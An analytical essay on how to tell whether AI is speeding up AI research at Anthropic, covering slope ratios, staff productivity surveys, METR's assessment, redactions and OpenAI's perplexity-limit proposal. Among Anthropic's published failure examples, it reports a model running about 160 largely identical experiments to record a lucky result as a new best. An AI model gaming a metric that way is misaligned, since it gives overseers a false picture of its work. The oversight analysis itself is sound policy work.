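Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days (0.167 years) later, on 7 April. Dividing the score gain by 0.167 multiplies it by 6, so each point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by 6 points a year. The slope depends just as much on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67, and the ratio would have been 2.9 instead of 4.3.

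Moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5 adds a second model to the later line and more than doubles the time it covers. A one-point error then changes the slope by only about 2 points a year. This estimate is better, but it is so close to the threshold that one more point on Mythos Preview's score would have raised the ratio above 2.

A rough calculation shows that this settles little. It assumes that Mythos Preview's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as Claude Fable 5's on the public index, and that the other scores have no error. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.3 to 2.4, and the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 30%. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the ratio almost certainly exceeds 2.

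The choice of breakpoint therefore determines how sure Anthropic must be about the cause. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the company should act if the probability that AI has doubled the pace is above 10%. If the pace has certainly doubled, Anthropic can wait only if it is at least 90% confident that AI is not responsible. If there is a 30% chance that the pace has doubled, about 67% confidence is enough.

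None of this shows whether the faster pace will last. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's eight earlier record-setting models, or about five months ahead. A company can get such a jump once by training a much larger model than before, and then return to its old pace. The jump also looked smaller compared with the whole field. *How good is Mythos?* found the model ahead by an average of a month or two on many high-quality public benchmarks, and by roughly three months on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

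A longer history of models helps less than one might expect, because only models that set a new record count toward the slope. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had not advanced beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next record-setting model came in June, and the company judged that its AI research abilities were on the expected trend.

### Human research or AI

Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of progress with AI compared with the pace without it, whereas the slope ratio compares the present pace with the past one. The two comparisons differ whenever something other than AI changes the pace. If the pace is now 28.8 points a year and AI multiplies progress by 1.3, the pace without AI would be about 22 points a year. The earlier pace was 15.5, so about half of the speed-up would have come from something other than AI.

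Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that something like this happened. The most direct is its interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify. They confirmed that the advances came from human research, without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time.

This is good evidence about where a particular idea came from, but weaker evidence of help spread across everyday work, such as faster coding and fewer bugs, which people might not mention when asked about a breakthrough. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the jump the identified advances explain. If they accounted for half of the 5.8 points, the slope since Opus 4.5 would still be about 1.4 times the earlier one.

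The policy sets a low standard of proof, since it only has to be *plausible* that automation accounts for much of a doubling. Anthropic therefore needs to show that a large contribution from AI is implausible, not just that human research is the more likely explanation. The interviews might show this, but Anthropic considers the details of the advance too sensitive to publish and shared more of them only with external reviewers.

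Another reason is that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview were overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

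Anthropic acknowledges that investigating only positive claims introduced a selection bias. The check can correct exaggerated claims but can't find contributions that nobody noticed. It also provides no evidence about what caused the bend, since Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself before it existed. It is better evidence of how much the model will speed up the development of its successors.

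### From productivity to progress

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be without any AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic says progress speeds up by much less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

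Anthropic does not publish the calculation, but a power law can reproduce it:

progress multiplier = (productivity uplift)^a

If a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace of progress, then 40^a = 2, and a is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. The present multiplier is 4^0.19, or about 1.3, so by this estimate AI makes progress about 30% faster. The result doesn't depend much on how literally one reads "ten times". The present multiplier would be about 1.4 if doubling the pace took only a 20-fold uplift, and about 1.25 if it took an 80-fold uplift.

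The main outside criticism is that the exponent is too low. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research organisation, uses a different formula:

progress multiplier = ⅔ × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

Two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms, which staff can find sooner if they work faster. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because experiments also need computing power, which stays the same. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

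| Estimate | Progress with a fourfold speed-up | Speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as a power law | 1.3 | about 40-fold |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.3 | 1.3 | about 21-fold |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.55 | 1.75 | about 5-fold |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.7 | 2.1 | about 4-fold |

With the highest exponent, a true fourfold speed-up would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. The formula matches Anthropic's 40-fold figure only with an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below the range that Redwood Research finds plausible. Anthropic may have allowed for research getting harder as the easier ideas run out, which the formula doesn't include.

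Redwood Research doesn't believe the fourfold figure either, at least as a measure of how much faster the whole company works. It guesses about 1.55 times, which its formula converts to 18% faster progress. The post notes that "productivity uplift" has several meanings. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast is worth much less than having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the speed, because people give AI many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

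A reader commenting on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that bottlenecks also matter. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding, and a model makes that part ten times as fast. She works only 1.8 times as fast overall, but she may report a much larger gain if she thinks mainly of the coding.

Anthropic later disclosed that the survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses from people who chose to take part, and warned against treating quick answers to such a question as reliable. This weakens the evidence for the fourfold figure and supports the view that the threshold was still some way off.

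So both sides put the present multiplier below 2, Anthropic because of its low exponent and Redwood Research because it thinks the true uplift is smaller. They disagree more about how soon the multiplier will reach 2. In Anthropic's survey two months earlier, the median uplift from Opus 4.6 was twofold. If the fourfold figure is right and each new generation doubles the uplift again, reaching 2 would take more than three generations with Anthropic's exponent and less than one with Redwood Research's central exponent. A developer that gets the exponent wrong could therefore have almost none of the preparation time it expects.

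### A late warning

Anthropic's remaining argument is that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave in building it. So even if AI caused the bend, Anthropic writes, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing".

This is correct about the timing, but Redwood Research objects that the conclusion seems backward. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, we would expect a stronger one to speed it up more. So a bend caused by AI would be a reason to worry about Mythos Preview, even though that model did not cause it. The argument also fits the policy poorly, since the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic *observes* as well as one it expects.

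The argument does show that a slope test gives its warning late. Suppose Mythos Preview doubled the pace of progress from 15 to 30 points a year as soon as Anthropic made it available internally, on 24 February, and a new record-setting model followed every four months. The first would be only 5 points above the old trend, less than Mythos Preview's lead, which Anthropic attributed to human research. The second would be 10 points above it. By then, Anthropic would have made as much progress in eight months as it previously made in 16.

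Anthropic says it wants the threshold to take effect early in a feedback loop. A slope test alone can't ensure this, so the company also has to estimate how much its current models will speed up the development of the next ones. It can then set a trigger with the same kind of safety margin as for time horizons, dividing the danger level by the growth before the next test and by the measurement error.

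The danger level is a multiplier of 2. If the uplift doubles before the next test, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.14, using Anthropic's exponent. The allowance for error is a factor of about 1.35, the ratio between the two estimates of progress with a fourfold speed-up, 1.75 and 1.3. Dividing the danger level by both factors gives a trigger of 2 / (1.14 × 1.35), or about 1.3. Anthropic's figures imply the same multiplier for Mythos Preview, so a developer that accepted the fourfold uplift should already have acted. If the true uplift was 1.55, the multiplier was only about 1.1, which is another reason to measure the uplift properly.

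### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic's decision depended most on its staff's experience with Mythos Preview. They had used the model extensively, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, judged that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic says this judgement is hard to justify to outsiders because the model does so well on any task clear enough to use as a test.

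It published three examples of failures instead. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even though the user had asked it twice to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software interface worked, when a single trial would have settled the question. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

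These are serious weaknesses in a researcher and evidence against full replacement. But Anthropic picked these examples to illustrate a conclusion, so they can't show how often the model fails. A model with such flaws could still speed up research if people check its work. Anthropic considers this route to a doubling unlikely because the model would need extreme strengths in core areas of AI research, which staff would notice.

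A survey of 18 staff was less reassuring than the one for Opus 4.5. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Even if the other 13 gave it no chance, the average probability is about 17%. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't follow up this time. The question also sets a lower bar than the current policy, under which a model would have to replace senior researchers too.

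External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and partly because it ran out of time. Unlike most research, the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback.

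Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Redwood Research wants a third party to survey staff and managers at AI companies, using precise questions. It also asks Anthropic to publish its model of how uplift affects progress or let outsiders review it privately. Either proposal would be more useful than refining the slope ratio further, since the ratio can't separate AI's contribution from people's.

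Anthropic could also have treated the threshold as crossed while it gathered better evidence. Its policy does not require a halt when the threshold is crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company instead commits to pursuing goals from its published safety roadmap, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company. Anthropic had already started the security projects by April, so a false alarm would have been less disruptive than a pause in development. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must also submit its risk reports to at least one disinterested outside expert, who could have examined the evidence that it withheld from the public.

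## METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the bend at Mythos Preview to human research, but too few models had followed to show whether the faster pace would last. METR later examined both the cause and whether the pace had lasted, with access to Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause.

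The evidence that the change has lasted is fairly good, at least for Anthropic's own models on clearly defined tasks. The evidence about its cause is weaker, and Anthropic had much of it removed before publication, so outsiders can't check that part. Whether the company has crossed its own threshold depends largely on how one reads the policy.

### Anthropic's figures before November

Anthropic's public statements after April put the speed-up below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public Risk Report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

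METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because the difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates.

Two system cards followed. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a figure of 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

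These figures come from different sets of models, and "at least 1.5" is only a lower limit. The August figure measures AI's contribution alone, so it is not a slope ratio. The figures therefore don't show that the pace dipped after April, when the slope ratio was at least 1.86, and then recovered.

### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

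METR asked for a lot of sensitive information and received most of it. The list that thezvi reproduces includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them. METR also saw which staff Anthropic credited with particular advances. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met often with METR's team. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

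METR compared growth on the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

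METR's overall judgement, based on the index and other evidence, is that the pace is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, but some disagreed.

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material.

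The redacted evidence did not make METR more certain about the pace of progress, though thezvi takes METR to be implying that it makes the case stronger. METR's final range, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than the interval from the index alone. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR may still have learned more about the cause from this evidence.

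### Why unreleased models matter

thezvi thinks Anthropic's unreleased models refute the argument that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump in capability, after which progress returned to its old pace. thezvi was already sceptical of this argument but considers it valid on the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

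Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated ratio modestly, from the 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9. But having the extra models makes it much easier to tell a jump from a faster pace, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. Mythos Preview could be 7.5 points above the old trend line in April 2026 either because it was a one-time jump, after which the old pace resumes, or because the pace doubled to 30 points a year in October 2025. The table shows how far above that line the later models would be in each case.

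| Model | One-off jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| April, public | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| June, public | 7.5 | 10 |
| July, unreleased | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| September, unreleased | 7.5 | 13.75 |
| October, unreleased | 7.5 | 15 |

If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope of a line through the two public models has a standard error of 17 points a year. The two versions of events differ by 15 points a year, so the public models' scores are too imprecise to tell them apart. With all five models, the slope's standard error falls to 5 points a year, a third of the difference, which is usually small enough to tell them apart.

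Most of this improvement comes from the longer period, not the larger number of models. The April and October models alone would give a standard error of a little under 6. So after a jump, a developer learns more from one model six months later than from several in the first few weeks.

Unreleased models can also distort the trend, partly because of how they are dated. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a model's release date is later than the date the company first had the capability. If an analyst dates public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the unreleased models appear too early and the line looks too steep. In the example, a six-week difference would add about 4 points a year to the slope even if the pace had not changed.

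The unreleased models may also share an advantage, such as a better harness or more familiarity with the company's own tests. If all three scored 3 points too high, the slope would rise by about 7 points a year, nearly half the difference between a jump and a doubled pace. Retesting a few old and new models with the same harness would reduce this error, but adding more models from the same source would not.

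Outsiders usually can't examine unreleased models, so they may detect an acceleration only months after it begins, or not at all if a company stops releasing its best models. A delayed release could look like slower progress on a public index while progress inside the company was speeding up. A regulator setting a threshold for the pace of progress would also need scores for internal models and the dates when developers began using them.

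### One company and the whole field

The estimated ratio of 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied these choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies to one set of choices, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty.

The most troubling variation includes models from all developers, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its starting pace look too slow and its later pace more impressive. Or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make their scores the misleading ones.

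Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for a threshold of 2. Suppose the index shows Anthropic's pace rising from 15 points a year to 28.5, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's models actually improved by 20 points a year in the earlier period, the true ratio is only about 1.4.

Catching up could have a similar effect. A company that overtakes its rivals must improve faster than they do for a while, even if no one's research has become more efficient. OpenAI's GPT-5 held the record on the public index in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held it in June 2026. This is a reason to compare one company's pace with the whole field's, though it doesn't show that catching up caused the acceleration.

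Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling. The record rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. The two indexes may disagree partly because they use different tests. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because he thinks programming and agentic skills matter more for a feedback loop in AI research.

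That is a good reason to use the AECI as a warning sign, but a weaker reason to treat it as a measure of progress in general. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's own warning that the acceleration might exist only on "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress could be slower on messier work, where people disagree about what a good answer looks like. This is a serious limitation for a threshold about research, because choosing which experiments to run is messy work.

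METR's choice of baseline, by contrast, makes the speedup look smaller, because it compares the past year with a period that was already fast. On the public index, the pace before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, so a company that had kept up with the field and then reached 28.5 points a year would have sped up by a factor of about 3.6. Under Anthropic's February baseline of 2018 to 2024, there would be little dispute about the speedup.

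### From a faster pace to its cause

A faster pace crosses Anthropic's threshold only if automated research is a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

The evidence is strongest against faster growth in training compute, which METR was confident did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs could still have been growing. If compute had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed to progress throughout but would not explain why progress sped up.

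Ruling out compute leaves several explanations besides AI, including more staff, better training data and a run of good human ideas. METR's records of headcount and of who made which advances are directly relevant to these explanations, but outsiders can't follow its reasoning in detail because of the redactions. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which somewhat supports Anthropic's judgement in April that people, not AI, caused the jump at Mythos Preview.

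If AI's contribution has grown since then, the year's average may hide an increase in pace. A straight line fitted to scores from October 2025 to October 2026 could give a ratio of 1.9 even if the pace was 1.6 times the old one in the first half and 2.2 times in the second. A developer would need the latest pace to set a safety margin, but half a year of scores would measure it much less precisely than a full year would.

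METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was twice the uplift they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

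Even if the 12-fold uplift is taken literally, how much faster progress becomes depends on the formula used. Anthropic's implied power law gives 1.6 times the normal pace, while Redwood Research's central formula gives 2.9 times. But Redwood Research's formula would also give 1.6 if the real speed-up of staff was only a little over threefold, so the survey can't show which formula is right without a better measure of the uplift.

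Another estimate is based on code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, accepted that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried.

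Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the weakest, since agents may write longer code than people do, or code that a person would not have thought worth writing. A twofold uplift would speed up progress by only 14% under Anthropic's formula and about 31% under Redwood Research's. Kwa's result is a lower limit, so it is compatible with METR's larger estimate but provides little support for it.

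Interviewees told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research rather than contributing on its own. The present acceleration therefore doesn't imply that models can replace researchers, which is the other way to cross Anthropic's threshold. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### How much AI multiplies progress

The 80% can be converted into the comparison that matters for the policy, between the pace with AI and the pace without it. Let r be the present pace divided by the earlier one, and s the share of the increase that comes from AI. If AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, then

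pace without AI = 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)

AI multiplier = r / pace without AI

If r is 1.9 and s is 80%, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the earlier pace, and AI multiplies this no-AI pace by about 1.6. The table gives the multiplier for other values of r and s within METR's range.

| Pace compared with before | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
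| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The multiplier exceeds 2 only in the bottom row, and only if AI causes most of the increase. The table slightly understates AI's role, because models gave some help before October 2025. If that help had already sped up progress by 10%, the central estimate would rise from 1.6 to about 1.75.

These estimates are higher than some outsiders had expected. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's judgement is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

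### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that it looked as though the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's formal position is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

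These two judgements are compatible, because models that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves can still speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

Cotra's reading is easiest to defend if "twice the normal rate" means twice the recent pace, which puts METR's central estimate right at the threshold. The index alone gives about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds 2, assuming that the errors on each side follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. By the cost rule, a developer should treat the threshold as crossed if it thinks a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

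The answer changes if the comparison is with the pace that Anthropic would have reached this year without AI. If other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, they raise that pace too, so the actual pace has to be about 2.7 times the past pace to be double what it would have been without AI. The interval from the index implies only about a 4% chance of this. METR's broader judgement implies about 18%, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the pace is more than 3 times the past pace, METR's upper figure. A developer that thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would act on the 18% estimate but not the 4% one.

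So two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy in force since July sets the threshold at twice the faster of the two baselines, which favours the second, stricter comparison. But the "expected" pace without AI has to be estimated, and if the only guide is the trend before October 2025, the two comparisons are the same.

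A safety margin makes the dispute less important. With the margin calculated from Anthropic's April figures, a developer that considers a multiplier of 2 dangerous should act at about 1.3. METR's central figures imply 1.6, so that developer should already have acted, whether or not AI had doubled the pace.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, replied in a post on the day METR published. In it, as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the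 policy.

McCandlish also defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable for technical details, but it applies less to the figures needed to judge the threshold, such as the estimated multiplier and the share of the increase due to AI, which reveal little about how to build a model.

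### The delay to the next training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then.

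Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it proactive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

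He also announced that Anthropic will limit the feedback loop by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same essay, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

A two-week wait would do little to slow the average pace. Staff can still use the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's extra help. Suppose the new model would raise AI's multiplier on the pace of progress from 1.6 to 1.8. Over 14 days, staff would lose 0.2 × 14, or 2.8 days of progress at the pace without AI, which would take about a day and a half to make up with the new model. A 90-day wait would take about ten days to make up.

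The two-week wait is more useful as time for Anthropic to test whether a new model is trustworthy before that model can affect its successor. This works only if testers can reach a conclusion in that time, and METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks.

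## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

Anthropic's two-week wait binds only Anthropic. On 22 November 2026, eight days before Amodei announced it, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for all leading developers. The developers would agree on a level of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text or code it has not seen. They would promise not to go below that level until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

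The limits would also depend on "other measurements", which Pachocki doesn't specify. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' report that he also did not explain how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

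Developers have tracked log-perplexity for years, but their records don't show what abilities a new level will bring. Log-perplexity is therefore a reasonable basis for a precautionary stop but a poor guide to what a model beyond the limit could do. Models with nearly the same log-perplexity have differed greatly in ability, and nobody knows how much further log-perplexity can fall.

### Predicting the next token

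A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the next three tokens in a program are "return", "total" and "/", and a model gives them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25%. The three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 0.73. A better model that gives the same tokens 95%, 60% and 40% scores 0.49. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the last token, which was the hardest to predict. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Researchers also call this number the loss, because pretraining works by reducing it.

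OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times. The middle column of the table shows each figure as the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
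| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown, but OpenAI expects more |

The mathematical results impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to reduce log-perplexity further, probably faster than researchers could improve monitoring.

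### From four transitions to a fifth

Pachocki doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted these abilities from the numbers. A comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* made the same point about GPT-3, arguing that a score of 0.80 bits per character on a standard text doesn't explain why a model is useful at that level and largely useless at 0.90. The only reason to expect surprises at 0.68–0.70 is therefore that earlier falls in the score brought them, so the next one probably will too.

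The record gives this some support. Its four levels are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.04 apart, so a further fall of about 0.07 would be a typical step. But OpenAI chose these levels after seeing what the models could do, which guarantees that every level in the table has a new ability beside it. A fairer test would fix the levels in advance, perhaps every 0.05, and count how many brought a new ability.

Whether the next abilities will be dangerous is much less certain. One of the four transitions, the one in cybersecurity, clearly brought a danger that called for stronger safeguards. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This puts the chance of such a danger at the next transition at (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 33%, with a 95% range from 5% to 72%. The estimate is probably too high, because the four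 levels are not a fair sample. Still, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, even a much lower estimate would justify caution.

The cyber transition was also less sharp than it appears in the table. Microsoft places the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (the model after pretraining) at roughly 0.82. OpenAI already treated Sol as "High" in cybersecurity, so a limit at 0.80 would not have prevented that level of ability.

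Other models fit the pattern worse. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 17 points between o1-preview and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed all of that progress.

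The flat stretch in the graph may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, so real progress could look like a standstill. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

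### The unknown floor

Even a perfect model could not reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some tokens cannot be predicted with certainty. For example, a programmer might name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason. The floor is the log-perplexity that remains when a model has learned everything there is to learn from the data, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its value.

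What a model can still improve is its avoidable loss, the part above the floor. The share of it that a step removes is

share removed = (old value − new value) / (old value − floor)

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the avoidable loss (0.07 / 0.26) if the floor is 0.5, and 44% (0.07 / 0.16) if the floor is 0.6. The table shows the same calculation for the earlier steps and two further ones.

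| Step | Share removed, floor at 0.5 | Share removed, floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.91 to 0.80 | 27% | 35% |
| 0.80 to 0.76 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.69 to 0.62 | 37% | 78% |
| 0.62 to 0.55 | 58% | impossible |

The next step is about as large as the largest one so far if the floor is 0.5, but larger than any previous step if the floor is 0.6, which makes past results a less reliable guide to its effects.

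Limits at equal intervals would therefore become steadily more permissive. Each of the three steps of 0.07 removes a larger share of the remaining avoidable loss than the one before. Pachocki also expects smaller gains in log-perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. If he is right, the later limits should be closer together.

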